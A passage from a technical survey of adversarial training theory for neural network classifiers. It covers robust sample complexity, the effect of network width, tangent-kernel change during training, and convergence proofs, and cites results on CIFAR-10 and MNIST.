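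The two results are compatible. Linear classifiers in d dimensions have a VC-dimension of about d, so the new theorems allow for about d examples, or 3,072 for inputs the size of CIFAR-10 images. In the Gaussian model, robust learning needs more examples than ordinary learning, about √d (55, ignoring constants) instead of one, but this is still below the worst case of about d.

The method also differs from plain adversarial training, which both papers treat as an approximate way of finding the classifier in the class with the lowest robust training error. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro had already shown that minimizing robust training error can fail completely, by constructing a class with VC-dimension 1 that no algorithm can learn robustly if its output has to belong to the class. The new method trains many robust classifiers on random subsets of the data and takes a majority vote at each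 point. Each classifier may fail somewhere in the ball around almost every new input, but the vote fails only if half of them fail at the same point.

Hanneke and Shaeiri's proof uses subsets that include each training example with probability 1/2. Suppose that for q of the examples, the vote of the classifiers trained without example i fails at some point z_i in the ball around example i.

1. At least half of the classifiers whose subsets omit example i are wrong at z_i. Classifiers trained on example i are right on its whole ball.
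2. It follows that at least 1/16 of all subsets produce a classifier that is wrong at q/5 or more of the points z_i.
3. The VC-dimension limits how many different patterns of errors can occur, so some pattern with r ≥ q/5 errors must be common.
4. That pattern can come only from subsets that omit the same r examples, and these are at most a fraction 2^(−r) of all subsets.

Steps 3 and 4 can both hold only if q is at most 60v, so the vote's expected robust error with m examples is at most about 60v/m.

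The vote can require many robust training runs. Montasser proves that in general their number must be at least on the order of the dual VC-dimension, another capacity measure, which can be as large as 2^(v+1) − 1 but is only about v for linear classifiers. Neither paper gives a guarantee for overparameterized networks, whose VC-dimension is far above the number of training examples. Hanneke and Shaeiri ask whether voting among adversarially trained networks would reduce robust overfitting, but they don't test it.

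### When extra width hurts

Li and colleagues' theorems concern what networks can represent. A larger network can represent everything a smaller one can, but training it may still produce a worse function. Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, work out exactly how this depends on width in a simple model.

The inputs are Gaussian, and each label y is x·β plus noise of variance τ², where β has length 1. The model is a random-features network with N neurons and a shifted ReLU, so adversarial training fits only the output weights. The loss is squared error, and the attacker can move each input by a Euclidean distance ρ. N, the number of training points n and the input dimension d all grow to infinity in fixed proportions.

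In this limit the attack becomes simple. It raises the absolute error at every training point by nearly the same amount, so training minimizes the average of

½(|y_i − f(x_i)| + ρS)²

where S is a measure of the network's slope that depends only on its output weights. This is the same form as the loss that Ribeiro and colleagues studied for linear regression. Hassani and Javanmard solve the problem exactly and express the robust test error through an optimization over five numbers, which a computer can carry out quickly. Simulations with d = 100 and n = 300 matched the formula closely.

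The table describes the curve of robust test error against N/n when there are three training points per dimension.

| Attack radius and noise | Robust test error as width grows |
| --- | --- |
| ρ close to 0 | Peaks at N = n, then falls, and is lowest at infinite width |
| ρ up to 0.5 without noise, or up to 0.05 with τ² = 0.5 | Lowest at some finite width above n, then rises |
| ρ of 1 or more | Rises to a peak above N = n, then falls, but stays above its starting value |

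The effect can be stronger with much more data. In one of their plots, for ρ = 0.1 and 100 or 1,000 training points per dimension, the error increases with width over the whole range.

For strong attacks, the trained network does worse at every width than a model that always outputs zero, which has an error of 1 + τ². This is less surprising than it sounds because even the true function x·β has a robust error of about τ² + 1.6ρτ + ρ², which at ρ = 1 is no better than 1 + τ². The best linear predictor improves on zero output by only about 10% at ρ = 1 without noise, and by almost nothing at τ² = 0.5. The results for weak attacks are more informative because a good robust predictor exists in that setting, yet extra width still makes the trained network worse.

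However, this setting favours small networks. The target is linear, so extra width does not help a network represent it. Training also runs to the exact minimum of the robust loss, whereas Rice and colleagues found wider networks more robust with early stopping.

### From expressive power and smoothness to test error

In their 2025 paper, Yu and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about width, for ordinary test accuracy. They study two-layer networks with weights between −1 and 1 that minimize the cross-entropy loss on N training points. If a network of width W₀ can classify the whole distribution with margin c, meaning that yf(x) ≥ c everywhere, then every minimizer of larger width W has an error of at most order

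W₀/(cW) + d(W₀ + c)√(log 4d)/(c√N)

plus a small term for the chance of an unlucky sample (Theorem 4.4). Extra width and extra data each reduce one of the terms, so overparameterization does no harm. The bound is loose, though. For d = 784, the second term is above 1 until N reaches about 5 million, even for very large margins, and MNIST has 60,000 training images.

Their Corollary 5.3 shows that for any width W₀, there is a distribution that a network of that width classifies perfectly, but for which learning can fail with fewer than about dW₀ examples, however wide the trained network is. A distribution that needs a large network to represent it can therefore also need a large dataset to learn, as with the hard grids of Li and colleagues.

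Their result on robustness (Theorem 6.2) covers training without an attack. Suppose that networks of width W₀ can fit the clean training points with margin c₀, but their average margin is at most c₁ once a certain perturbed copy of each point joins the dataset. The robust test accuracy of the trained network is then at most about

1 − (c₀ − 2c₁)/(dW₀)

apart from corrections for width and sample size. For 60,000 points in 784 dimensions, the sampling correction is about 0.013. The theorem therefore has no force unless c₀ is above roughly 1.3% of dW₀, which is about the largest output such a network can produce.

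More and colleagues approach robust test error from the law of robustness. Bubeck and Sellke had called the connection between the two a fantastic open problem. Suppose the labels contain noise of variance σ², and a function with Lipschitz constant L has mean squared error R on the clean training points. An attack of radius ρ changes each output by at most Lρ, so the robust training loss is at most (√R + Lρ)². No function can have a test loss below σ². Therefore

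robust test loss − robust training loss ≥ σ² − (√R + Lρ)²

With σ² = 0.25, R = 0.04 and Lρ = 0.1, the robust training loss is at most 0.09 and the gap is at least 0.16.

This gap comes from fitting noise rather than from the attack, and it is largest at ρ = 0, where it is ordinary overfitting. The inequality doesn't include the number of parameters, so it does not carry over the part of the law of robustness that concerns network size.

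More and colleagues then restrict the analysis to functions with small robust loss and derive a lower bound on L that depends on the radius. The bound applies only if R is below σ² by more than a constant times n^(−1/d). For CIFAR-10, n^(−1/d) is 0.996, and σ² is at most 1 for labels between −1 and 1, so in practice the bound is useful only for low-dimensional data.

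## What experiments show about width and about kernel change

According to the convergence theorems, a sufficiently wide network reaches low loss on adversarially perturbed training points while its tangent kernel barely changes. In image classifiers of practical size, the loss does fall as the network gets wider. But the kernel changes substantially in the first few epochs of adversarial training, and a classifier that keeps its initial kernel gains almost no robustness.

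### Width and the loss on attacked training points

Mądry and colleagues tested the effect of network size on MNIST by repeatedly doubling a tiny convolutional network, which began with layers of 2 and 4 filters and 64 fully connected neurons. The smallest networks, when trained against PGD, predicted the same class for every digit. On CIFAR-10, they compared a residual network with a version ten times wider, against attacks that could change each pixel by up to 8/255. Widening the network reduced the final training loss against PGD from 1.11 to 0.02 (random guessing among ten classes gives 2.3), but raised test accuracy against PGD only from 43.7% to 45.8%.

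The fall in training loss is what the theorems suggest, but it only weakly supports their particular argument, because a larger network can represent more functions however it is trained. The networks are also far narrower than the theorems require.

The loss in this experiment is the surrogate loss, so the worst-case robust loss could be higher. To see how much PGD might miss, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers far above the rest, so the two losses are probably close unless a ball contains high-loss points that gradient steps almost never reach.

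### Whether extra width helps on test images

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, write the training objective as

clean loss + λ × (loss under attack − clean loss)

With λ = 1 this is ordinary adversarial training. TRADES replaces the bracket with a penalty on how much the attack changes the network's predictions. Wu and colleagues trained 34-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 with width factors of 1, 5 and 10, and attacked them with 20-step PGD at a radius of 8/255. They also report perturbation stability, the share of test images whose predicted class the attack does not change, whether or not the prediction is correct. It equals one minus Zhai and colleagues' instability.

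The table gives their TRADES results. The fourth row divides robust accuracy by clean accuracy.

| | Width 1 | Width 5 | Width 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean accuracy, λ = 6 | 76.3% | 84.4% | 84.9% |
| Perturbation stability, λ = 6 | 69.3% | 68.3% | 67.3% |
| Robust accuracy, λ = 6 | 47.8% | 54.5% | 54.2% |
| Correct predictions that survive the attack, λ = 6 | 63% | 64% | 64% |
| Best λ of those tried | 9 | 12 | 18 |
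| Robust accuracy at the best λ | 48.0% | 55.6% | 56.4% |

At λ = 6, the value from the original TRADES work, doubling the width from 5 to 10 didn't improve robust accuracy, and stability fell with every increase in width. Wu and colleagues conclude that wider networks need a larger λ. When they tuned λ for each width, the widest network was the most robust, although the last doubling added less than one percentage point.

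Their claim that wider networks are more vulnerable needs a qualification. An attack that tries to cause errors rarely changes a prediction that is already wrong, so the narrow network's many errors raise its stability score. Among images that the network classifies correctly, the share it still classifies correctly under attack hardly depends on width (fourth row). With ordinary adversarial training, though, this share falls from 62% at width 1 to 59% at width 10, so some of the loss of stability is real.

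Wu and colleagues look to the lazy regime for an explanation. They prove that, for the deep ReLU networks of Gao and colleagues, the slope of the loss with respect to the input is at most of order √(mH), where m is the width and H the depth. This is only an upper bound, so it can't show that wider networks are steeper. At the random start, the output of such a network has a slope of about √d at any width. The measurements by Wu and colleagues are better evidence, because the largest input gradient along the attack's path during TRADES training was generally larger in wider networks.

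Tuning λ on a wide network takes a lot of compute, so they also tested a shortcut. They tuned λ on a very small network, recorded the ratio between the clean loss and the robustness term, and then adjusted λ while training the wide network to keep the same ratio. At width 10, this reached 56.5% robust accuracy in 50 GPU hours, compared with 56.4% in 192 hours when they tried every value.

In the random-features model of Hassani and Javanmard, extra width can hurt under weak attacks. The flat results at λ = 6 look similar, but the tuned results don't, and the model keeps the training objective fixed as width grows. Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, also questions whether width makes robust generalization harder. Chu compares Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class of models can fit random signs, under the clean loss and under the worst loss in each ball. Earlier bounds on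 the gap between the two grow with depth and width, but in Chu's experiments the gap did not grow sharply with either.

### Data and compute

Adding data has raised robust test accuracy much more than adding width. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured both effects on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255. They trained residual networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images from image generators, and showed each image to the network only once. They then fitted the formula

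test loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images, and E the loss that would remain with unlimited N and D. The values of B and E fall as the synthetic images become more like real ones.

The formula gives the best split of a given compute budget between a larger network and more data. If the synthetic images were as good as real ones, both should grow at about the same rate, so ten times more compute would go into a network about 3.0 times larger and a dataset about 3.3 times larger.

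A network with 267 million parameters held the previous record, with 70.7% accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. With the same training compute, a network with 79 million parameters trained on more data reached 71.6%. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues set a new record of 73.71% with a 94-layer network trained on 500 million samples. Its accuracy on clean images was 93.68%.

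The table compares these results with the earlier ones, all for CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255. Mądry and colleagues used PGD, which is a weaker attack than AutoAttack, so their figure somewhat overstates robustness.

| Source | Network | Training data | Attack | Robust test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mądry and colleagues | Residual network, width 10 | 50,000 images | PGD | 45.8% |
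| Wu and colleagues | 34 layers, width 10 | 50,000 images | AutoAttack | 54.7% |
| Wu and colleagues | 28 layers, width 10 | Extra unlabelled images | AutoAttack | 60.0% |
| Wu and colleagues | 28 layers, width 20 | Extra unlabelled images | AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 82 layers, width 8 | Mostly synthetic images | AutoAttack | 71.6% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 94 layers, width 16 | 500 million samples, mostly synthetic | AutoAttack | 73.7% |

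Judging by the sizes of its 70-layer and 82-layer relatives, the most robust network in the table has about 365 million parameters, fewer than its 500 million training samples. It therefore isn't overparameterized in the sense of the convergence theorems, which describe networks large enough to fit their whole training set under attack. Such networks, like the wide network of Mądry and colleagues, have a large gap between training and test accuracy.

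The fitted formula also predicts a ceiling of about 90% robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching it would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, whereas their largest run used somewhat more than 10²¹. Three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong, to find out why the ceiling is below 100%. Assuming people would classify all the other images correctly, average human accuracy is also about 90%. Using these answers and GPT-4's, the team judged that 727 of the images no longer showed their original class clearly. Some had become ambiguous, and others looked like a different animal or vehicle.

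The study is small, and the attack targeted the network rather than the people, but it suggests that the correct label changes inside the ball for about 7% of the test images. Without those images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.5%. The theory in the earlier sections assumes that the label stays the same over the whole ball, and increasing the width cannot correct a wrong label.

### How to measure kernel change

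The tangent kernel of a finite network depends on its current weights, so researchers can recompute it after every epoch. For an image classifier with ten outputs, each output has its own kernel, and researchers usually average the ten. Computing the full matrix for 50,000 training images takes too much computation, so they use a few hundred images.

The usual measure of change between two kernel matrices K₁ and K₂ is the kernel distance

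S(K₁, K₂) = 1 − Tr(K₁ᵀK₂) / (‖K₁‖·‖K₂‖)

where Tr is the trace and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This is one minus the cosine of the angle between the matrices, treated as long vectors. Suppose that at first a gradient step on one of two images has no effect on the other, so the matrix has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. If the off-diagonal entries then grow to 0.5, the distance is 0.11. If all entries instead double, the distance is 0, because the measure ignores scale.

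In the lazy regime, the distance between a network's kernel and its initial kernel stays near 0 throughout training. Three studies tracked this distance in adversarially trained networks, and none found that it stayed near 0.

### When the kernel changes

In *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training* (2022), Loo, Hasani and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 100 epochs, mostly with an attack radius of 4/255. With or without attacks, the kernel changed rapidly at first and was close to its final form within about 30 epochs, but adversarial training produced a different kernel from ordinary training. When they trained on clean images for 50 epochs and then switched to attacked ones, the kernel changed again after the switch, but much less than at the beginning, so the two trained kernels are more like each other than like the initial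 one.

Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, found a similar pattern in a six-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255. The kernel rotated farther from its starting point under adversarial training than under ordinary training, but it also settled earlier. The kernel's size, which the distance ignores, kept growing under ordinary training and ended up orders of magnitude larger than under adversarial training. They suggest the intuitive explanation that a robust classifier should be more cautious about treating two images as similar.

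In a longer run, the kernel did not settle permanently. In *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and cut the learning rate by a factor of ten at epochs 100 and 150. (A different Li and colleagues proved the exponential lower bounds on network size.) They found three stages.

| Epochs | Kernel |
| --- | --- |
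| 1 to about 10 | Changes rapidly |
| About 10 to 100 | Almost constant |
| 100 to 200, after the first cut in the learning rate | Changes sharply again |

Loo and colleagues stopped at epoch 100, and Tsilivis and Kempe never changed the learning rate, which may be why neither group saw the third stage. Rice and colleagues also cut the learning rate at epoch 100, and their networks began to lose robustness shortly afterwards. The kernel was therefore probably changing in the period that theories of robust overfitting are meant to explain, yet some of these theories, like Fu and Wang's, assume a fixed kernel. The 2023 study doesn't investigate whether the kernel change causes the overfitting.

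The studies disagree about the middle stage. Li and colleagues report that all the training methods they compared reach the same kernel before the first cut and diverge only after it, whereas Loo and colleagues find distinct kernels well before epoch 100. An experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that any early difference is unimportant. They trained a network on clean images for the first 100 epochs and on attacked images for the last 100, and it was about as robust as one trained on attacked images throughout. Training time fell from 18,000 to 11,500 seconds, and switching at epoch 140 reduced it to 8,900 seconds.

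Results also differ somewhat on how adversarial training changes the kernel's eigenvalues. Loo and colleagues measure the effective rank, which is 1 if a single eigenvalue dominates and equals the number of images if all eigenvalues are the same. They find a higher effective rank under adversarial training, so more directions matter. Li and colleagues find the same before epoch 100, but afterwards the difference between ordinary training and PGD training disappears. Tsilivis and Kempe find that adversarial training concentrates more of the kernel's squared norm in the top 20 eigenvalues, which seems to be the opposite effect. The results need not conflict, because the two measures weigh small eigenvalues differently and the networks differ.

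### Robust and non-robust parts of a fixed kernel

The eigenvalues matter because they determine what a lazy network learns first. Tsilivis and Kempe split the fully trained kernel predictor into one function per eigenvector of the kernel matrix K on the training inputs X. If v_i is an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ_i and y is the list of labels, its function is

f_i(x) = (v_i·y/λ_i) · K(x, X)v_i

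and the predictor is the sum of all the f_i. After training for time t, a lazy network has learned a fraction 1 − exp(−λ_i t) of f_i. At t = 1 it has learned nearly all of a function with eigenvalue 10, and about 10% of a function with eigenvalue 0.1.

Tsilivis and Kempe treat each f_i as a separate classifier and measure its accuracy on held-out images (usefulness) and under a one-step attack (robustness). For infinitely wide fully connected and convolutional networks, on MNIST and on the cars and planes in CIFAR-10, the functions with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust. Many functions with smaller eigenvalues were useful but lost nearly all their accuracy under attack, and their input gradients looked like noise to a person.

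A lazy network trained on clean images therefore learns robust features first and accurate but fragile ones later. This agrees with Hou, Peng and Yang's finding that early stopping protects kernel predictors, although their theorem concerns noisy labels.

Tsilivis and Kempe tested whether keeping only the robust functions of an ordinary kernel gives a robust classifier. They ranked the functions by robustness and added them back one at a time. On cars and planes this gave some robustness, with the best result at an intermediate number of functions. On the ten digits of MNIST, no number of functions gave a classifier that was both accurate and robust. In their view, some form of adversarial training is needed because the robust parts of an ordinary kernel are not enough.

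The same paper confirms that when a network trains in the lazy regime, where the assumptions of kernel theory hold, the kernel correctly predicts both what the network learns and which attacks fool it. Tsilivis and Kempe trained two-layer networks with 1,000 and 10,000 neurons at a small learning rate and computed attacks from the infinite-width kernel alone. These attacks lowered the networks' accuracy about as much as attacks computed from the networks' weights, and robust accuracy eventually fell to zero.

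### What happens when the kernel is frozen

Freezing the kernel at different times shows how much of a network's robustness depends on kernel change. Loo and colleagues train a network normally for t epochs, then replace it with its linearization around the current weights and train that for another 100 epochs. They also subtract the network's output at epoch t, so the new classifier's output starts at zero and the first t epochs can help only through the kernel. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 4/255.

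| Frozen kernel | Images in the second stage | Clean accuracy | Accuracy against PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initial kernel | Clean | 34.1% | 0.0% |
| Initial kernel | Attacked | 10.5% | 6.3% |
| After 10 epochs of adversarial training | Clean | 81.7% | 62.1% |
| After 100 epochs of adversarial training | Clean | 79.7% | 55.5% |
| After 100 epochs of adversarial training | Attacked | 81.2% | 57.5% |
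| After 100 epochs of ordinary training | Clean | 85.1% | 41.4% |
| After 100 epochs of ordinary training | Attacked | 84.9% | 76.2% |
| Not frozen, 100 epochs of adversarial training | – | 81.6% | 51.8% |

With the initial kernel, adversarial training does no better than guessing. After ten epochs of adversarial training, a linear model that uses the resulting kernel and is fitted only to clean images classifies most test images correctly under PGD attack. At a radius of 8/255, classifiers built on adversarially trained kernels were again more robust than those from ordinary adversarial training, with robust accuracy of 49.2% against 35.8%.

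Even the kernel from ordinary training gives some robustness, although the network it comes from has none. According to Loo and colleagues, this is because the network's output accumulates contributions from every kernel it has had, and by about epoch 30 it has already fitted the data using early, fragile kernels. The later, more robust kernel contributes little until the experimenters discard the early output and start again from zero.

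A stronger attack could considerably lower the robust accuracies of the frozen classifiers. Loo and colleagues warn that PGD was designed for ordinary networks and that nobody has shown it to be effective against linearized ones. They have no clear explanation for the most striking figure, 76.2%, which is 24 points above ordinary adversarial training. A stronger attack wouldn't undermine the finding that the initial kernel fails, because it would only make that kernel look worse.

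Starting from the kernel at epoch 10, Loo and colleagues also trained the real network, rather than its linearization, on clean images, again subtracting the earlier output. Robust accuracy was 45.0%, compared with 62.1% for the linearization, even though the kernel had moved by a distance of only 0.014. A distance that looks small can therefore accompany a large change in robustness. Batch normalization rescales each layer's activations using running averages of their statistics. When Loo and colleagues let those averages change during the second stage, the linearized classifier's clean accuracy dropped from 81.7% to 30.8%. The convergence theorems cover networks without batch normalization.

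Tsilivis and Kempe linearized their network after 0, 25 or 50 epochs and continued adversarial training on the linear model. Training did not collapse, but it made less progress than in the original network. The earlier they linearized, the larger the gap between clean and robust accuracy.

All three studies keep the width of the trained network fixed, so they don't show whether the kernel would change less in a much wider one. But extra width alone seems unlikely to make the initial kernel perform well. Fu and Wang's infinitely wide networks, whose kernels never change, reached at most 26.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, at the larger radius of 8/255 and with 12,000 images.

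The initial kernel's poor results also indicate which part of the convergence argument fails. For a linearized network the regret bound holds at any width, whichever epoch the kernel comes from, so with enough steps adversarial training must do about as well as the best weights within a moderate distance. It did badly on the initial kernel and well on the trained ones, so unless 100 epochs were too few, the initial kernel has no good robust classifier within that distance. Gao and colleagues needed to assume that there is one for their existence theorem, and in these networks the assumption seems to become true only after the kernel has changed.

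## Convergence proofs that let the weights move far

The image classifiers in the previous section became robust only after their kernels had changed. The regret theorems don't cover that part of training, because they require the weights to stay near their random initialization, where the loss is almost convex. A few later analyses let the weights move much farther, but they require conditions on the data, the activation or the attack. Some prove that adversarial training converges, while others only describe its early steps or where it ends up if it converges.

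### Data with a linear margin

Mianjy and Arora (2023), in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, proved convergence for two-layer networks of any width m, from any initialization. The activation is the leaky ReLU, σ(z) = max(z, αz) with α between 0 and 1, so an inactive neuron still has slope α. The loss is the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−z)), where z = yf(x) is positive when the network classifies the example correctly. At each step, training draws a fresh example, perturbs it adversarially within a Euclidean distance ρ, and updates the weights by gradient descent. The proof uses output weights of size 1/√m.

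Every input must have length at most R, and the data must have a linear margin γ > ρ, meaning that some unit vector v satisfies y(v·x) ≥ γ for every example. The size of the loss's slope, g = 1/(1 + e^z), is close to 0 when the network is confidently right and at least 1/2 when it is wrong.

1. Let V be the set of weights in which each neuron points along v or −v, according to its output sign, scaled to total length 1. An attacked point x′ still has y(v·x′) ≥ γ − ρ, wherever in the ball the attack put it. Every neuron has slope at least α, so a gradient step with step size η raises the inner product W·V by at least ηgα(γ − ρ).
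2. The same step raises ‖W‖² by at most 3η. The network's output is proportional to the scale of W, so the part of the step that lengthens W is 2ηgz, and gz never exceeds 1. The remaining part is at most η if η ≤ 1/(R + ρ)².
3. W·V can't exceed ‖W‖, because V has length 1. If g stayed above ε on average, W·V would grow in proportion to the number of steps T, while ‖W‖ grows only like √T. So g must fall below ε on average within order 1/ε² steps.

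Mianjy and Arora adapted this argument from proofs about ordinary training, and it resembles the classical analysis of the perceptron. It compares W with a direction, whereas the regret argument compares W with a good network near the start, so the weights can grow without limit. Starting from different weights only adds their length to the right side of step 3, and extra width changes nothing because the effect in step 1 is an average over neurons.

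Since every example is new to the network, the bound applies to unseen data. The bound holds for any attack that stays in the ball. If the attack is exact, an expected g of at most ε means the robust test error is at most 2ε, because g is at least 1/2 wherever the attack succeeds. With R = 1, γ = 0.3, ρ = 0.1, α = 0.5 and a start of length 1, reaching a robust test error of 10% takes about 195,000 examples.

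The theorem relies mainly on its data assumption, however. The vector v is already a perfectly robust linear classifier, so the theorem shows that a network can learn a robust classifier where a linear model could too. The assumption excludes the linearly separable classes in the exponential lower bound of Li and colleagues, whose margin was no larger than the attack radius. The number of steps also grows as 1/α², so the guarantee does not cover an ordinary ReLU, where α = 0.

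### What it costs to prove that PGD works

Mianjy and Arora also wanted a guarantee for PGD, which earlier convergence proofs had assumed. They changed the loss that the attack maximizes from log(1 + e^(−z)) to its reflection, −log(1 + e^z). With two classes, both losses increase as z decreases, so they have the same worst point in the ball and only the size of PGD's steps changes. At z = 5 the slope has magnitude 0.007 for the ordinary loss and 0.993 for the reflected loss, so PGD on the ordinary loss hardly moves when the network is confident.

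Using the reflected loss can make a large difference when evaluating a network. On the MNIST digits 0 and 1, Euclidean PGD on the ordinary loss fooled a normally trained network on 0.3% of test images, while PGD on the reflected loss fooled it on 25.6%. The reflected loss made little difference in training on CIFAR-10, where networks trained with 16-step attacks at 8/255 reached a robust accuracy of 48.9% with the ordinary loss and 48.8% with the reflected one.

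Their Theorem 3.4, for PGD on the reflected loss, bounds a weaker quantity than robust test error. It rescales the weights to total length 1 and counts an input as an error only if some attack pushes z below −β, where β is at least 2ρ(1 − α). The proof needs this tolerance because PGD may miss an attack that only just changes the sign of z.

This tolerance makes the guarantee much weaker for typical activations. Moving the input a distance ρ changes the rescaled network's output by at most ρ, according to a bound in Mianjy and Arora's proof. If α is at most 1/2, the tolerance β is at least ρ, so an attack can never turn a correctly classified input into a counted error. The theorem then guarantees no more than ordinary test accuracy. This calculation is not in the paper, which does acknowledge that proving the result for β = 0 is an open problem except in the linear case α = 1. The paper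 also notes that smaller output weights allow any β above zero, but they shrink the outputs by the same factor, so the guarantee is no stronger.

The version with an exact attack is therefore the more informative result.

### Noisy labels in very high dimension

Real data contain wrong labels, so no classifier has a margin on every example. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and Arora, 2024) handles this case for two-layer networks. In benign overfitting, a model fits even the wrong training labels and still predicts new data about as well as possible.

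In their model, an input from class +1 is μ plus random noise, and an input from class −1 is −μ plus random noise. The noise has d independent coordinates of size about 1. A small fraction p of the labels are wrong. The attack finds the exact worst-case perturbation within a Euclidean radius ρ of at most ‖μ‖, but the first training step uses no attack. The neurons start in pairs whose outputs cancel, with weights so small that the first gradient step is larger than them. The weights then grow without limit, so training is not lazy.

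Wang, Zhang and Arora prove that the robust training loss falls below any target and that the network gives every attacked training point its assigned label, even if that label is wrong. On new data, the robust test error is at most

p + 2 exp(−c‖μ‖²(‖μ‖√(n/d)/C − ρ/‖μ‖)²)

for constants c and C, provided that ρ/‖μ‖ is at most ‖μ‖√(n/d)/C. Smooth activations need no minimum width, and ReLU networks need a width of only order log n.

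The linear classifier w, the sum of all training inputs each multiplied by its label, shows how this is possible. When the weights start near zero, the first gradient step moves the neurons roughly along w. An example setting is n = 100, ‖μ‖ = 10 and d = 20,000, with 10% of the labels wrong.

- **A new input.** The 90 correct and 10 wrong labels leave 80 copies of μ in w, plus 100 noise vectors, for a total length of about 1,600. The score w·x of a new input from class +1 averages 8,000 with a standard deviation of about 1,600. An attack of length 1 lowers it by 1,600, so the classifier almost always finds the true class, and its robust test error is about 10%, the noise rate.
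- **A mislabelled training point.** Its own term in w contributes about 20,000 toward the wrong label, and the other terms contribute about 8,000 against it. The remaining 12,000 is far more than an attack of length 1 can remove.

Memorizing a wrong label does little harm here because the noise in one input is nearly orthogonal to the noise in every other. The main lemma shows that the slopes g of any two training examples differ by at most a constant factor throughout training, so the few mislabelled points never dominate the gradient. The convergence part follows the same pattern as Mianjy and Arora's proof, with μ as the comparison direction.

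Wang, Zhang and Arora address the apparent conflict between these results and robust overfitting by pointing out that their data model is specific and that the attack is weak relative to the signal. The theorem also needs the input dimension d to be at least a constant times n², so with 3,072 inputs, as in CIFAR-10, it allows at most about 55 training images. The paper describes the training dynamics as nearly linear. The weights move far, but mostly along the direction of a good linear classifier.

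### Any data distribution

In *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Training for Shallow Neural Networks* (2024), Zhang, Wang and Arora drop all assumptions on the data. They study two-layer networks with a smooth activation and logistic loss, and allow any starting weights and any perturbation sets. The attack must come within a small error of the highest loss in each set.

These proofs use the fact that the robust training loss of such a network is almost convex everywhere, not only near the initial weights. If the inputs have length at most 1 and the activation's slope changes at a rate of at most 1, then adding ‖W‖²/(2√m) to the robust loss makes it convex, where W is the weight matrix and m is the width. At width 10,000, the robust loss itself therefore has a downward curvature of at most 0.01 in any direction.

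The argument for test data rests on stability, meaning how much the trained weights change if one training example is different.

1. Train two copies of the network on sets that share all but one of their n examples. The differing example pushes the copies apart by at most order η/n per step, or ηT/n over T steps.
2. If the loss were smooth and convex, the shared examples would not push the copies apart. The robust loss has kinks where the worst point in a ball jumps, which adds a term of order η√T. An imperfect attack adds another term.
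3. If the final weights are a distance D apart, the robust loss of the two copies on any example differs by at most D. Replacing a training example with a new one therefore hardly matters, and robust test loss must be close to robust training loss.

The width has to be at least of order η²T², which one can also read as a rule to stop training early. With η of order 1/√T, T up to order n² and a width of order T, the lowest expected robust test loss over the run is at most

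1.1 · L(W) + order of (‖W − W₀‖² + 1)/√T

where L is the robust test loss and W can be any weights. For n = 1,000, ignoring constants, this means a million steps and a million neurons. If a robust network lies at distance 10 from the start, the extra loss is about 0.1. In place of a data assumption, then, the bound needs a robust network near the start, much like the theorems of Gao and colleagues.

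The paper places the result beyond the lazy regime, and the proof does not keep the weights close to W₀. But the bound is useful only for comparison weights W with ‖W − W₀‖² well below √T, and T is at most of order m. For smooth activations, the linearization error is of order ‖W − W₀‖²/√m, so the network is nearly linear between W₀ and every such W. The theorem does add freedom in choosing the starting weights, which could come from a pre-trained network. This is consistent with the finding of Loo and colleagues that a linearized network becomes robust when it starts from the weights after ten epochs of adversarial training.

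An alternative algorithm replaces the robust loss with a smoothed version, its Moreau envelope, which removes the η√T term but requires solving a separate min-max problem at every step. Earlier stability bounds for general non-convex losses, such as those in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (Xiao et al., 2022), suggest that in long runs robust test accuracy falls with the attack radius at a rate between √T and T.

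A bound on the best step does not show that training converges. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, prove that it may not, even for a linear classifier, if the learner and the attacker alternate best responses. The game still has a unique equilibrium, which is robust. Refitting completely in each round is more extreme than taking small gradient steps, but *AT-Field* (2026) reports cycles under gradient descent too, caused by training examples in different batches, so even the training loss may not converge.

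### Mean-field theory

One of the two approaches called mean field describes a very wide two-layer network by the distribution of its neurons' weights. The network's output is an average over its m neurons, and with this 1/m scaling, training is not lazy even at infinite width. The squared loss is convex in the distribution, however far individual neurons move. If the attacker also chooses a distribution, over perturbed data, the loss is linear in that distribution. The min-max problem is then convex-concave, which makes it much better behaved. *Mirror Descent-Ascent for mean-field min-max problems* (2024) gives adversarial training in this form as a motivating example. Updating whole distributions still differs substantially from running gradient descent on a finite network with one attacked copy of each input.

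The other approach studies deep networks at random initialization. In *Adversarial Training from Mean Field Perspective*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2023) apply it to networks with L layers of width N, with or without shortcuts (connections that add a layer's input to its output). They show that at very large width, the entries of the network's input gradient behave like independent Gaussian variables, which gives an upper bound on how much an attack can change the output. They add this bound to the ordinary loss, in place of the attack's actual effect, and calculate how gradient descent changes the weights.

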